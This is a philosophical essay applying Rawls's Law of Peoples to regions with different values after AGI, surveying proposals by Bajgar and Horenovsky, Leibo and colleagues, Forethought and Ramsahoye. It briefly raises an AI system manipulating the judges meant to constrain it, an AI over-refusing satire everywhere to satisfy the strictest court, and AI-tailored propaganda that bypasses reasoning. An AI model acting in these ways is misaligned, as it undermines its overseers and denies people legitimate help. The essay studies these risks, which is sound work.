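In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky develop the appeal to human rights into a scheme with courts. They want every civilian AI system to respect an agreed set of negative rights, whatever else its owner wants it to do. Negative rights, such as the right not to be tortured, protect people from interference, whereas positive rights entitle them to something, such as schooling. A household robot assigned to keep the floors clean, for example, could succeed by locking the family out, so it needs a limit on its methods as well as a goal.

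Governments would list the protected rights in an international convention. National courts would apply it to the makers and operators of AI, and a specialised international agency could handle disputes between states. An action would comply with human rights if these courts and agencies would judge that it did. AI systems would learn to predict the judgments from past cases, legislation and human feedback, and would drop any plan that seemed likely to be judged a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that a capable system would have an incentive to manipulate the judges, which is a serious unsolved problem.

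They draw on Rawls only for the idea of an overlapping consensus, which they take from an article he published in 1987. They don't use the Law of Peoples. They think countries can agree on basic protections without agreeing on the reasons, and that even authoritarian governments will want to stop machines from deciding on their own to violate rights.

This is plausible, but it is also why the agreement would achieve less than Rawls's. The convention would restrain machines but not rulers, and Bajgar and Horenovsky set aside military and security uses of AI. A government could therefore sign the convention and prevent household robots from harming people while its police persecuted a minority, which would make it an outlaw state in Rawls's terms.

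Bajgar and Horenovsky's scheme could also spread one region's judgments to the others. They say that AI systems could play safe by avoiding anything that might count as a violation anywhere in the system. This works well for killing, but if judges in one region ruled that mocking a religion violates its followers' rights, a cautious AI would refuse to help satirists mock it in any region. Bajgar and Horenovsky would give regional courts some latitude to reflect local values, but this would not help satirists in more permissive regions if AI systems follow the strictest court.

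Companies and governments have also connected AI with human rights in recent years, though neither has adopted this scheme. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published principles it used to train its Claude models, some based on the Universal Declaration. One favours answers that support freedom, equality and a sense of brotherhood, which echoes Article 1, an article Rawls regarded as a liberal aspiration and not as a human right proper.

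In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds governments but lets them exempt activities that protect their national security. It also requires them to protect democratic processes, so it suits an association of democracies better than a society that includes decent nonliberal peoples.

### Permanent disagreement

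A consensus on human rights still requires people to agree on something important. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, prefer to assume as little agreement as possible. Most of them work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would come to share one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry.

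Their evidence is that many disagreements have survived education, information and long discussion. They also fear that a search for the one correct set of values will become coercive, because it treats everyone who disagrees as mistaken. They would ask how people can live together instead of how to align AI with human values. The quilt in their title, an image from the American philosopher Richard Rorty, stands for a society of communities that keep their own values and are held together by conventions and institutions.

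Under one proposal, a company could supply a general AI model that follows fundamental safety rules, and communities could adapt the rest of its behavior to their own norms. A seminary and a secular university could use versions of the same model that discuss scripture differently. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would each hold some authority over AI, so that no one group could dominate the others.

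Leibo and colleagues cite Rawls only for *A Theory of Justice*, as an example of the attempt to refine people's flawed judgments into more correct ones. This is an odd use of him, since his later work treats reasonable disagreement as permanent. They think a divided society can hold together because people accept the procedure behind its common rules, but also because people follow those rules from self-interest, habit or fear of the state. The later Rawls would call an arrangement that depends on interest or fear a *modus vivendi*, and he wanted peoples to have something better. Leibo and colleagues could answer that most societies have had to rely on such arrangements.

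Leibo and colleagues' approach makes it hard to say what any community must never do. They accept that almost everyone condemns certain extreme acts, such as war crimes, but regard the norms against them as products of history that people defend because they are useful. If a community kept slaves, the others could punish it under a rule they had established. But Leibo and colleagues could not say, as Rawls does, that the rule binds the slaveholders whether or not anyone has established it.

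The communities that Leibo and colleagues describe also differ from Rawls's peoples in size and kind. They include trade unions and religious groups, so one person may belong to several. Leaving one is therefore less drastic than emigrating, but Leibo and colleagues do not discuss a right to leave.

### Viatopia and compromise

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, focuses more on where a divided society should be heading than on how to hold it together. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill uses "viatopia" to mean a stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even though nobody can yet describe that future. He rejects trying to design a perfect society now, because earlier generations' utopias look appalling to us and ours would probably look appalling to our descendants.

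MacAskill applies the idea of primary goods, from Rawls's domestic theory, to whole societies. He thinks societies need certain things whatever future their members want. His provisional list includes material abundance, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He would also keep many futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. He doesn't mention the Law of Peoples or divide viatopia into regions.

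MacAskill's reason for keeping options open would give a region like Kazanistan a less secure place than Rawls does. If different ways of life deserve protection because nobody yet knows which is best, that protection weakens as people learn more. Rawls offers Kazanistan equal standing even though he is already convinced that liberal democracy is better.

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), Forethought also examines how far groups with very different moral views could get by compromise and trade if they never come to agree. For example, a group that cares most about preserving wilderness on Earth could give up its claims in space to a group that wants to settle distant planets, in return for that group's claims to the forests. Both would get most of what they wanted.

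In a reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, they say they don't expect AI advice to bring everyone to the same moral views, even in the long run. They also accept that blackmail may remain a problem. For example, a group might threaten to breed and torture animals just to get others to pay it not to. The more those others cared about animals, the more they would have to pay.

Rawls's peoples choose their terms without knowing how strong they are, so nobody can gain from a threat at that stage. In a bargain between actual groups, the terms depend on what each group owns and what it is prepared to do. Peaceful trade would leave most groups better off than conflict, but it needs rules forbidding certain threats, and the groups can't rely on trade to supply those rules.

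### Many communities under one framework

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, Rawls's colleague at Harvard and one of his best-known critics, proposed rules for a society of many different communities in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. He imagined a world where anyone could leave a community for a better one, and asked which communities would last. He thought the closest real-world equivalent was a framework in which people may found communities, join them and try to persuade others to do the same, but may not force their ideal on anyone.

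A community within Nozick's framework may be very strict, even banning private property or requiring daily prayer, because its members chose to live there and can leave. Nozick recognised that this reasoning doesn't cover children, who did not choose their community and need to learn about the alternatives.

In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, Ramsahoye (2026) adapts Nozick's framework to a world with AGI and never mentions Rawls. He thinks the framework is the closest thing to a consensus among people who write about AI alignment and the long-term future. He bases this on his reading of their work, so it may be weak evidence of what other people want.

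Ramsahoye worries mainly about the boundaries between communities. If ideas and people move freely, a powerful culture could use AI-written propaganda to absorb all the others, but communities that close their borders and filter what their members read protect their cultures by trapping people inside. He hopes that defences can be selective, keeping out manipulation while letting people and ordinary arguments through, and he accepts that nobody knows whether this is possible.

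All communities would have to meet minimum liberal standards, especially the freedom to leave and enter. People dissatisfied with every existing community would have a right to found a new one. He thinks this requires something like a democratic world federation, which is close to the world government that Rawls rejected.

If a regime trapped its members, the federation could use targeted, non-violent measures to dismantle it. It would use containment against cultures that tried to take over others. If containment became impossible, Ramsahoye would exclude those cultures from the system, and he mentions "even elimination" in brackets. He doesn't say what elimination would involve, and the idea is hard to reconcile with his preference for voluntary cooperation.

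Ramsahoye also raises a difficulty for any theory that relies on the right to leave. A state with advanced AI might design its members' minds to share its values from the start, so that nobody would leave even if its borders were open. The community would pass Nozick's test, since no one in it would want to be anywhere else.

### How the proposals differ

| Proposal | Who are the parties? | What binds everyone? | What happens to violators? | Can individuals leave? |
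|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel | People with different beliefs, worldwide | Human rights, as a limit on AI | Not specified | Not specified |
| Bajgar and Horenovsky | States that sign a convention | Negative rights, which AI systems must respect | Courts penalise makers and operators, and an agency may judge states | Not specified |
| Leibo and colleagues | Communities of many kinds | Basic safety rules for AI and shared procedures for settling conflicts | Social and legal sanctions from several authorities | Not specified |
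| Forethought | Groups with different moral views | No fixed minimum | Not specified | Not specified |
| Ramsahoye | Self-governing communities | Liberal standards, above all free exit and entry | Containment, non-violent intervention or exclusion | Yes, and they may found new communities |

None of these writers applies Rawls's theory of decent peoples to self-governing regions. Gabriel comes closest, but he uses Rawls to find principles for AI systems. The proposals therefore have no equivalent of Rawls's Kazanistan, a society that liberals consider unjust but still accept as a permanent equal.

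Ramsahoye's standards would sort societies differently from Rawls's. A kind monarch who consults nobody would meet the most important of these standards if he opened his borders, but Rawls would keep him out of the Society of Peoples. Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined example of a decent society, helps people to emigrate but may refuse immigrants, since Rawls allows peoples to limit immigration. It would fail Ramsahoye's requirement of free entry, as would most of today's liberal democracies.

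## Could Rawls's terms govern regions with different values after AGI?

Rawls wrote nothing about AI. Applying his terms to a civilisation divided among groups with different values means extrapolating from premises he stated for the world he knew, so the conclusions are conjecture. Three imaginary regions help keep them concrete.

Suppose AI does nearly all the work and people live in three regions with different values. The liberal region has elections and equal rights. The religious region resembles Rawls's Kazanistan, with an official faith, high offices reserved for believers and a council for every group. In the contented region, the founders used genetic design and early training to make every later member enjoy life there and approve of its institutions. Its councils ask each group for objections every year, and nobody has ever made one. The liberal and religious regions share a planet,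 while the contented region is in a star system ten light-years away.

### Peoples or holders of power?

Rawls's terms apply between peoples, whose members share sympathies and whose governments answer to them and honor fair terms with other peoples. Shared sympathies may be the easiest condition to meet, because groups that settled together around shared values could have more in common than the citizens of most countries today. Rawls accepts such sympathies "no matter what their source may be" (p. 24), so a new settlement could meet this condition even though it lacks the shared political past that John Stuart Mill thought was their strongest source.

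Government is a harder case because rulers with AI workers and AI soldiers could do without anyone's loyalty. Rulers have usually needed the people they rule to work, pay taxes and fight. Even Kazanistan's rulers depend on the loyalty of the minorities in their army. Rawls's tests don't cover whether rulers depend on their members, but members whom the rulers don't need have little power over them. If the rulers ignore an objection made through a council, members can't put pressure on them by refusing to work or serve.

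Whether a region is a people would therefore depend largely on who controls its AI. The liberal region qualifies if its parliament and courts can redirect the systems that run the police. If a few founders own those systems and can overrule everyone, the region is at best a benevolent absolutism, even if its members are fond of one another. Dividing territory among whoever held power at the time would create few peoples. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* raises a related worry that the fewer people hold power, the less likely any of them is to hold the correct moral view.

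### Would regions have anything to fight about?

Rawls explains peace among liberal peoples by their satisfaction and by trade, which he thinks, following Montesquieu, makes people industrious and honest and tends to lead to peace (p. 46). AGI could make peoples more satisfied, since no region would need to fight for food or fuel. But it could also reduce trade, because a region whose machines made everything at home would have little reason to trade, and would lose the regular dealings through which peoples come to trust one another.

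Abundance satisfies only people whose wants have limits. The religious region wants its temples, its schools and a quiet life, and one star is enough for that. A region that wants as many happy people as possible can always use another star. Forethought calls such values linear in resources and suggests that they may become more common in very rich societies, as people satisfy their other wants. These values conflict with one of the conditions for lasting peace that Rawls takes from Raymond Aron, that no political unit tries to extend itself to increase its material or human resources (p. 47). A region that seeks unlimited growth fails this condition even if it doesn't want to rule anyone.

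A region might gain lasting power over its neighbours without conquering them. According to *how to make the future better*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority without any military action. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a region that captured a thousandth of its output would have about two million times the sunlight the Earth receives. Its neighbours would then stay independent only as long as it let them, even if it had broken no treaty. Rawls's eight principles don't forbid this, and he supports his indifference to wealth gaps between well-ordered peoples with examples in which one becomes twice as rich as another.

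Fear could start a war between regions that want nothing from each other. If attack became much easier than defence, each might strike first in case the other did. Rawls thinks liberal and decent peoples could ban nuclear weapons among themselves fairly easily, though they would have to keep some as long as outlaw states existed (p. 9). A ban on AI weapons would work only if each region could find out what the others were building, and a report from the contented region would be at least ten years old when it arrived.

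AI might also make promises easier to trust. Forethought suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could enable iron-clad contracts. For example, the regions might let a jointly designed system control their weapons and refuse any order to attack. Rawls wants a different kind of stability, in which people act from a sense of justice that they acquired by growing up under just institutions and taking part in them (p. 13, note 2). The system would also come close to the world government he rejects. He quotes Kant's view that laws lose vigour as a government's territory grows (p. 36, note 40). An AI enforcer might not have this weakness, which would make despotism the greater danger. The regions could reduce that danger by limiting the enforcer to stopping attacks, with no power over anyone's domestic institutions.

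### Members who never object

Rawls's hope that decent societies will reform assumes that every society keeps changing. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely persistent effects. They include AGI-enforced institutions, the first immortal beings, the design of new beings and the ability to make lasting changes to oneself. Each could block a way that societies have reformed. For example, an immortal ruler would have no successor to change the policies, and an AI judge that applied the founding law exactly as written would never stop enforcing a bad law.

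Ramsahoye describes an extreme case, in which a state designs its members to share its values, and a milder one, in which AI steers people's thinking so gradually that they experience the result as their own choice. Either would undermine the assumption, which Rawls takes from Rousseau, that laws can vary but human nature is given (p. 7). The founders of the contented region instead chose the laws first and then made people to suit them.

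If people support their institutions for generations without coercion, that is usually some evidence that the institutions are tolerable, but it is much weaker evidence when the same founders designed both the institutions and the people. The contented region is also a counterexample to Rawls's claim that it takes oppression to keep a whole society attached to one doctrine. Rawls was describing people as they are, whereas the founders could design people who all agree without being forced to.

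They could reply that every society does something similar. Rawls himself expects people who grow up under just institutions to affirm them (p. 7), and children never choose their genes or their upbringing. But an ordinary upbringing leaves children able to reject what they have learned, and under free institutions some always do.

A useful test, though not one Rawls proposes, is whether the members' contentment changes with their circumstances. Suppose a crop failure halves the rations in the contented region. If members complain and the council acts, their silence in other years is some evidence of how they are faring. If they stay just as cheerful while their children go hungry, consulting them is an empty formality. One of Rawls's guidelines for Kazanistan requires each group's representatives to know and share its fundamental interests (p. 77), and people who can't notice that they are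 starving hardly know theirs. The test is less helpful for members who would complain about hunger but could never object to being ruled.

The religious region could reach a similar point more directly. Suppose its rulers develop a treatment that makes it almost impossible to lose one's faith. Forcing it on the children of religious minorities would be persecution. Rawls's terms are less clear about requiring it only for children of the official faith. His list of human rights includes freedom of thought, but he asks only for a "sufficient measure" of liberty of conscience, and the treated children would grow up to worship as they wished. If human rights are what people need to carry out their duties as members of groups, the treatment might even help them do so.

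It would damage the rest of his theory, however. The reforms in the position of women that Rawls imagines in Kazanistan came from dissent, which would end if believers could no longer doubt the rulers' interpretation of the faith. The treatment would also stop the moral learning through which Rawls expects peoples to grow attached to the law, so relations with other regions could stop developing. A region that fixed its values while it still regarded the terms as a truce would always regard them that way. If a region instead fixed its members' loyalty to the Law of Peoples, it would be a very reliable neighbour, but Rawls's definition would not count that loyalty as stability for the right reasons.

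### Leaving across ten light-years

Rawls relies on emigration to make unequal religious freedom easier to accept. Between the liberal and religious regions this could work much as it does now, since a dissident need only cross a border. But a ship from the contented region, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, would take a century to reach either of them, and an emigrant who first asked whether they would admit her would wait twenty years for the answer. Her right to leave would be little more than a formality, which Rawls wants to avoid. A right to found a new settlement nearby, which Ramsahoye wants for people who dislike every existing community, would protect members better, though those designed to be content would never use either right.

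Distance has an advantage, because invasion would take a lot of time and resources. Ramsahoye compares it with the mountains and remote islands that once sheltered small cultures, and expects it to let local values persist for thousands of years. But distance would protect bad practices too. Ramsahoye's own example of outsiders ending a local practice is the East India Company's ban on widow burning. If a region ten light-years away began to keep slaves, the news would take ten years to arrive, and a rescue expedition would take another century. In a widely scattered civilisation, most regions might be like the isolated societies that Rawls thinks we cannot influence. Rawls's sixth principle, on human rights, would still bind them, but others could do little to enforce it.

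### Moralities that care what happens everywhere

Many people hold values that they apply to other societies as well as their own. Rawls allows a people to care how others live. A decent people may seek wider influence, but only in ways compatible with the independence of other societies, "including their religious and civil liberties" (p. 64). Four kinds of universal morality show how much this permits.

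Followers of a missionary faith can accept the condition if they believe that only free conversion counts. If they think they have a duty to convert others by force, their region becomes an outlaw state once it acts on that belief.

AI complicates this distinction, which assumes that people can ignore a missionary. Ramsahoye imagines propaganda that AI tailors to each reader's psychological weaknesses to bypass critical thought. A region that converted its neighbour this way would violate the neighbour's independence as surely as if it had invaded, and it would not be decent under the condition on page 64.

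People who want to end animal suffering everywhere will find Rawls's terms harder to accept. Suppose many citizens of the liberal region think the religious region's farms are a moral disaster. Rawls's list of rights includes none for animals, so the liberal region may not impose sanctions. Its citizens may criticise the farms and raise private money to replace them. They can accept these limits if they think nobody may coerce a decent people for the sake of animals, but they have to live beside something they regard as an atrocity.

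Forethought would add trade, so that a minority concerned about the welfare of digital beings could pay an indifferent majority to treat those beings better. Rawls advises liberal governments against paying other peoples to become more liberal. Extending this advice to every moral cause would rule out many of these trades, but it need not extend that far, because paying a people to run its farms differently is much less of an affront than paying it to change its constitution.

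A region that wants to maximise total happiness in the universe could also sign the treaty. But if it would break the treaty as soon as it calculated that war would produce more happiness, it fails the condition that a decent people have no aggressive aims. A utilitarian region could meet this condition if it held that treaties are worth keeping even when breaking one looks beneficial, because nobody can cooperate with a partner that keeps reconsidering whether to honour its agreements.

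Ramsahoye thinks even cultures that would take over the world if they could might accept a region of their own, because something is better than nothing. He adds that they might only be pretending, and that wanting the whole world while confined to part of it could be miserable. Forethought gives a reason to expect the worst quarrels between regions that resemble each other. No shared project would satisfy two people who care most about worshipping different gods, but either could easily strike a bargain with an environmentalist.

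### Dividing what nobody owns

Rawls takes boundaries as given. He accepts that they are historically arbitrary, but defends them by arguing that land deteriorates unless a definite agent is responsible for it and bears the loss of neglecting it (pp. 38–39). This is a reason to make somebody responsible for each star, but it doesn't help decide who. His first principle forbids a people to annex its neighbour, but doesn't cover unowned territory.

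Rawls's method could be extended to the division. Representatives who didn't know how advanced their region's technology was would have good reason to reject a first-come, first-served rule. They would still need to decide what each region's share should depend on. If it depended on population, the contented region could manufacture members to claim more. Rawls holds each people responsible for the size of its population, and says that it can't make up for failing to control its numbers by taking another people's land (p. 39). By the same reasoning, the regions could fix the shares at the founding.

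Shares could also depend on what each group wants. Forethought imagines that people with ordinary moral views take the Milky Way and a smaller group of utilitarians takes all the other reachable galaxies, so that both get nearly everything they hoped for. But a group with modest wants would have little and live beside a vastly larger neighbour. The religious region might be happy with one star but need more, or a very firm guarantee, to be safe.

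Forethought points out that if the bargaining happened now, many people could get most of what they want with few resources, before great wealth leaves them with only the wants that no amount satisfies. But today's countries are not sorted by values. If their governments did the bargaining, a religious minority scattered across twenty countries would have nobody to claim a region for it. Somebody would have to represent individuals, or at least groups that cross borders, before there were regions for Rawls's terms to govern. That is much closer to the single original position of Beitz and Pogge than to Rawls's own.

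### The three regions and the tests of decency

The table applies Rawls's tests to the three regions, assuming that they have settled their boundaries.

| Test | Liberal region | Religious region | Contented region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no aggressive aims | Yes, unless it tries to "free" the contented region | Yes, if its missionaries only persuade | Yes |
| Secures human rights | Yes, for its human citizens | Yes, but unclear if it fixes children's faith | No obvious violation, but freedom of thought is doubtful |
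| Gives members a political role | Yes, if elected officials control the AI | Yes, if the rulers still answer its councils | Only if members are able to object |
| Law imposes duties, not just force | Yes | Yes | Members obey gladly, but perhaps could not do otherwise |
| Result | Liberal people | Decent people, at least until it uses the treatment | Undecided |

The contented region passes many of the tests that Kazanistan passes, and its members have fewer complaints, since none of them resents being kept out of office. They may also have what Rawls calls the capacity for moral learning, because they know right from wrong as their society understands it (p. 66). Many liberals would still find this region the most disturbing of the three, probably because they think people should be able to question the life they were given. Rawls attributes that ability to the citizens of a democracy, who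 see themselves as able to revise their idea of a good life (p. 33), but his criteria of decency don't require it.

The crop failure case allows a more definite answer. If members would be content with anything, they have no meaningful political role, and the region is most like a benevolent absolutism, which others must leave alone but need not recognise. If members would object when their lives got worse, the case for recognition is much stronger. Sanctions seem wrong either way, since they would hurt innocent people who don't want rescuing.

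All three regions may fail the human rights test because of how they treat AI systems. Rawls wrote his list of rights for human beings, and it protects the members of a people. If some AI systems have interests of their own, a region that consults every human could still depend on slave labour. It is also unclear what a right to life would mean for a mind that its owner can pause or copy. Rawls's argument that slavery leaves no real cooperation could extend to such minds if they can recognise duties. It applies less clearly to a system that can suffer but can't take part in social life, and his terms don't specify which machines, if any, are members.

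### The best case for adopting the terms

A region that expects its neighbours to press it until it becomes liberal has reason to arm, to hide its research and to seize resources before they do. Rawls's terms remove much of that reason. They offer the region a standing that doesn't depend on its strength or on how many others share its values, provided it keeps the peace, respects a few urgent rights and genuinely consults its people. Without such terms, the region would have to bargain for its safety, and Forethought doubts that groups with different values would agree on a stable legal system that prevented threats.

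Rawls's terms also set a minimum standard of conduct. If regions relied on trade alone, one could keep slaves until someone paid it enough to stop. Rawls's terms forbid slavery outright, and each region can accept the ban for its own reasons. Governments already know most of the eight principles from international law, so they wouldn't have to invent a constitution for the universe during an upheaval.

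### The best case against

Rawls accepts Kazanistan's injustice in a world where rulers die and children come to doubt what their parents taught them. If a region can prevent such doubt and its rulers can live forever, recognising it may protect the same injustice for as long as the region lasts. Liberals who wrongly recognised such a region might never be able to correct their mistake. Ramsahoye would regret a world of unchanging societies even if every one of them were good, because societies that never change can't learn from one another.

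Inspection offers only limited protection. A region could pass every test when it joined and begin the treatment a year later, and by the time the others withdrew recognition, the children would have grown up. The terms could also come too late to secure fair relations, because some regions might already have gained enough power in the race for unclaimed resources to ignore the terms.

This case is stronger than the case for adopting the terms as they stand, but two additions would answer much of it: an agreement on unclaimed resources before anyone can take them, and a rule that no region may remove its members' ability to object. The rule would weaken Rawls's position somewhat, because the rulers of the religious region could fairly say that it protects doubt, which liberals value more than they do. But it would not require them to become liberal. They could keep their reserved offices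 and teach every child the faith, as long as they left the child able to reject it.
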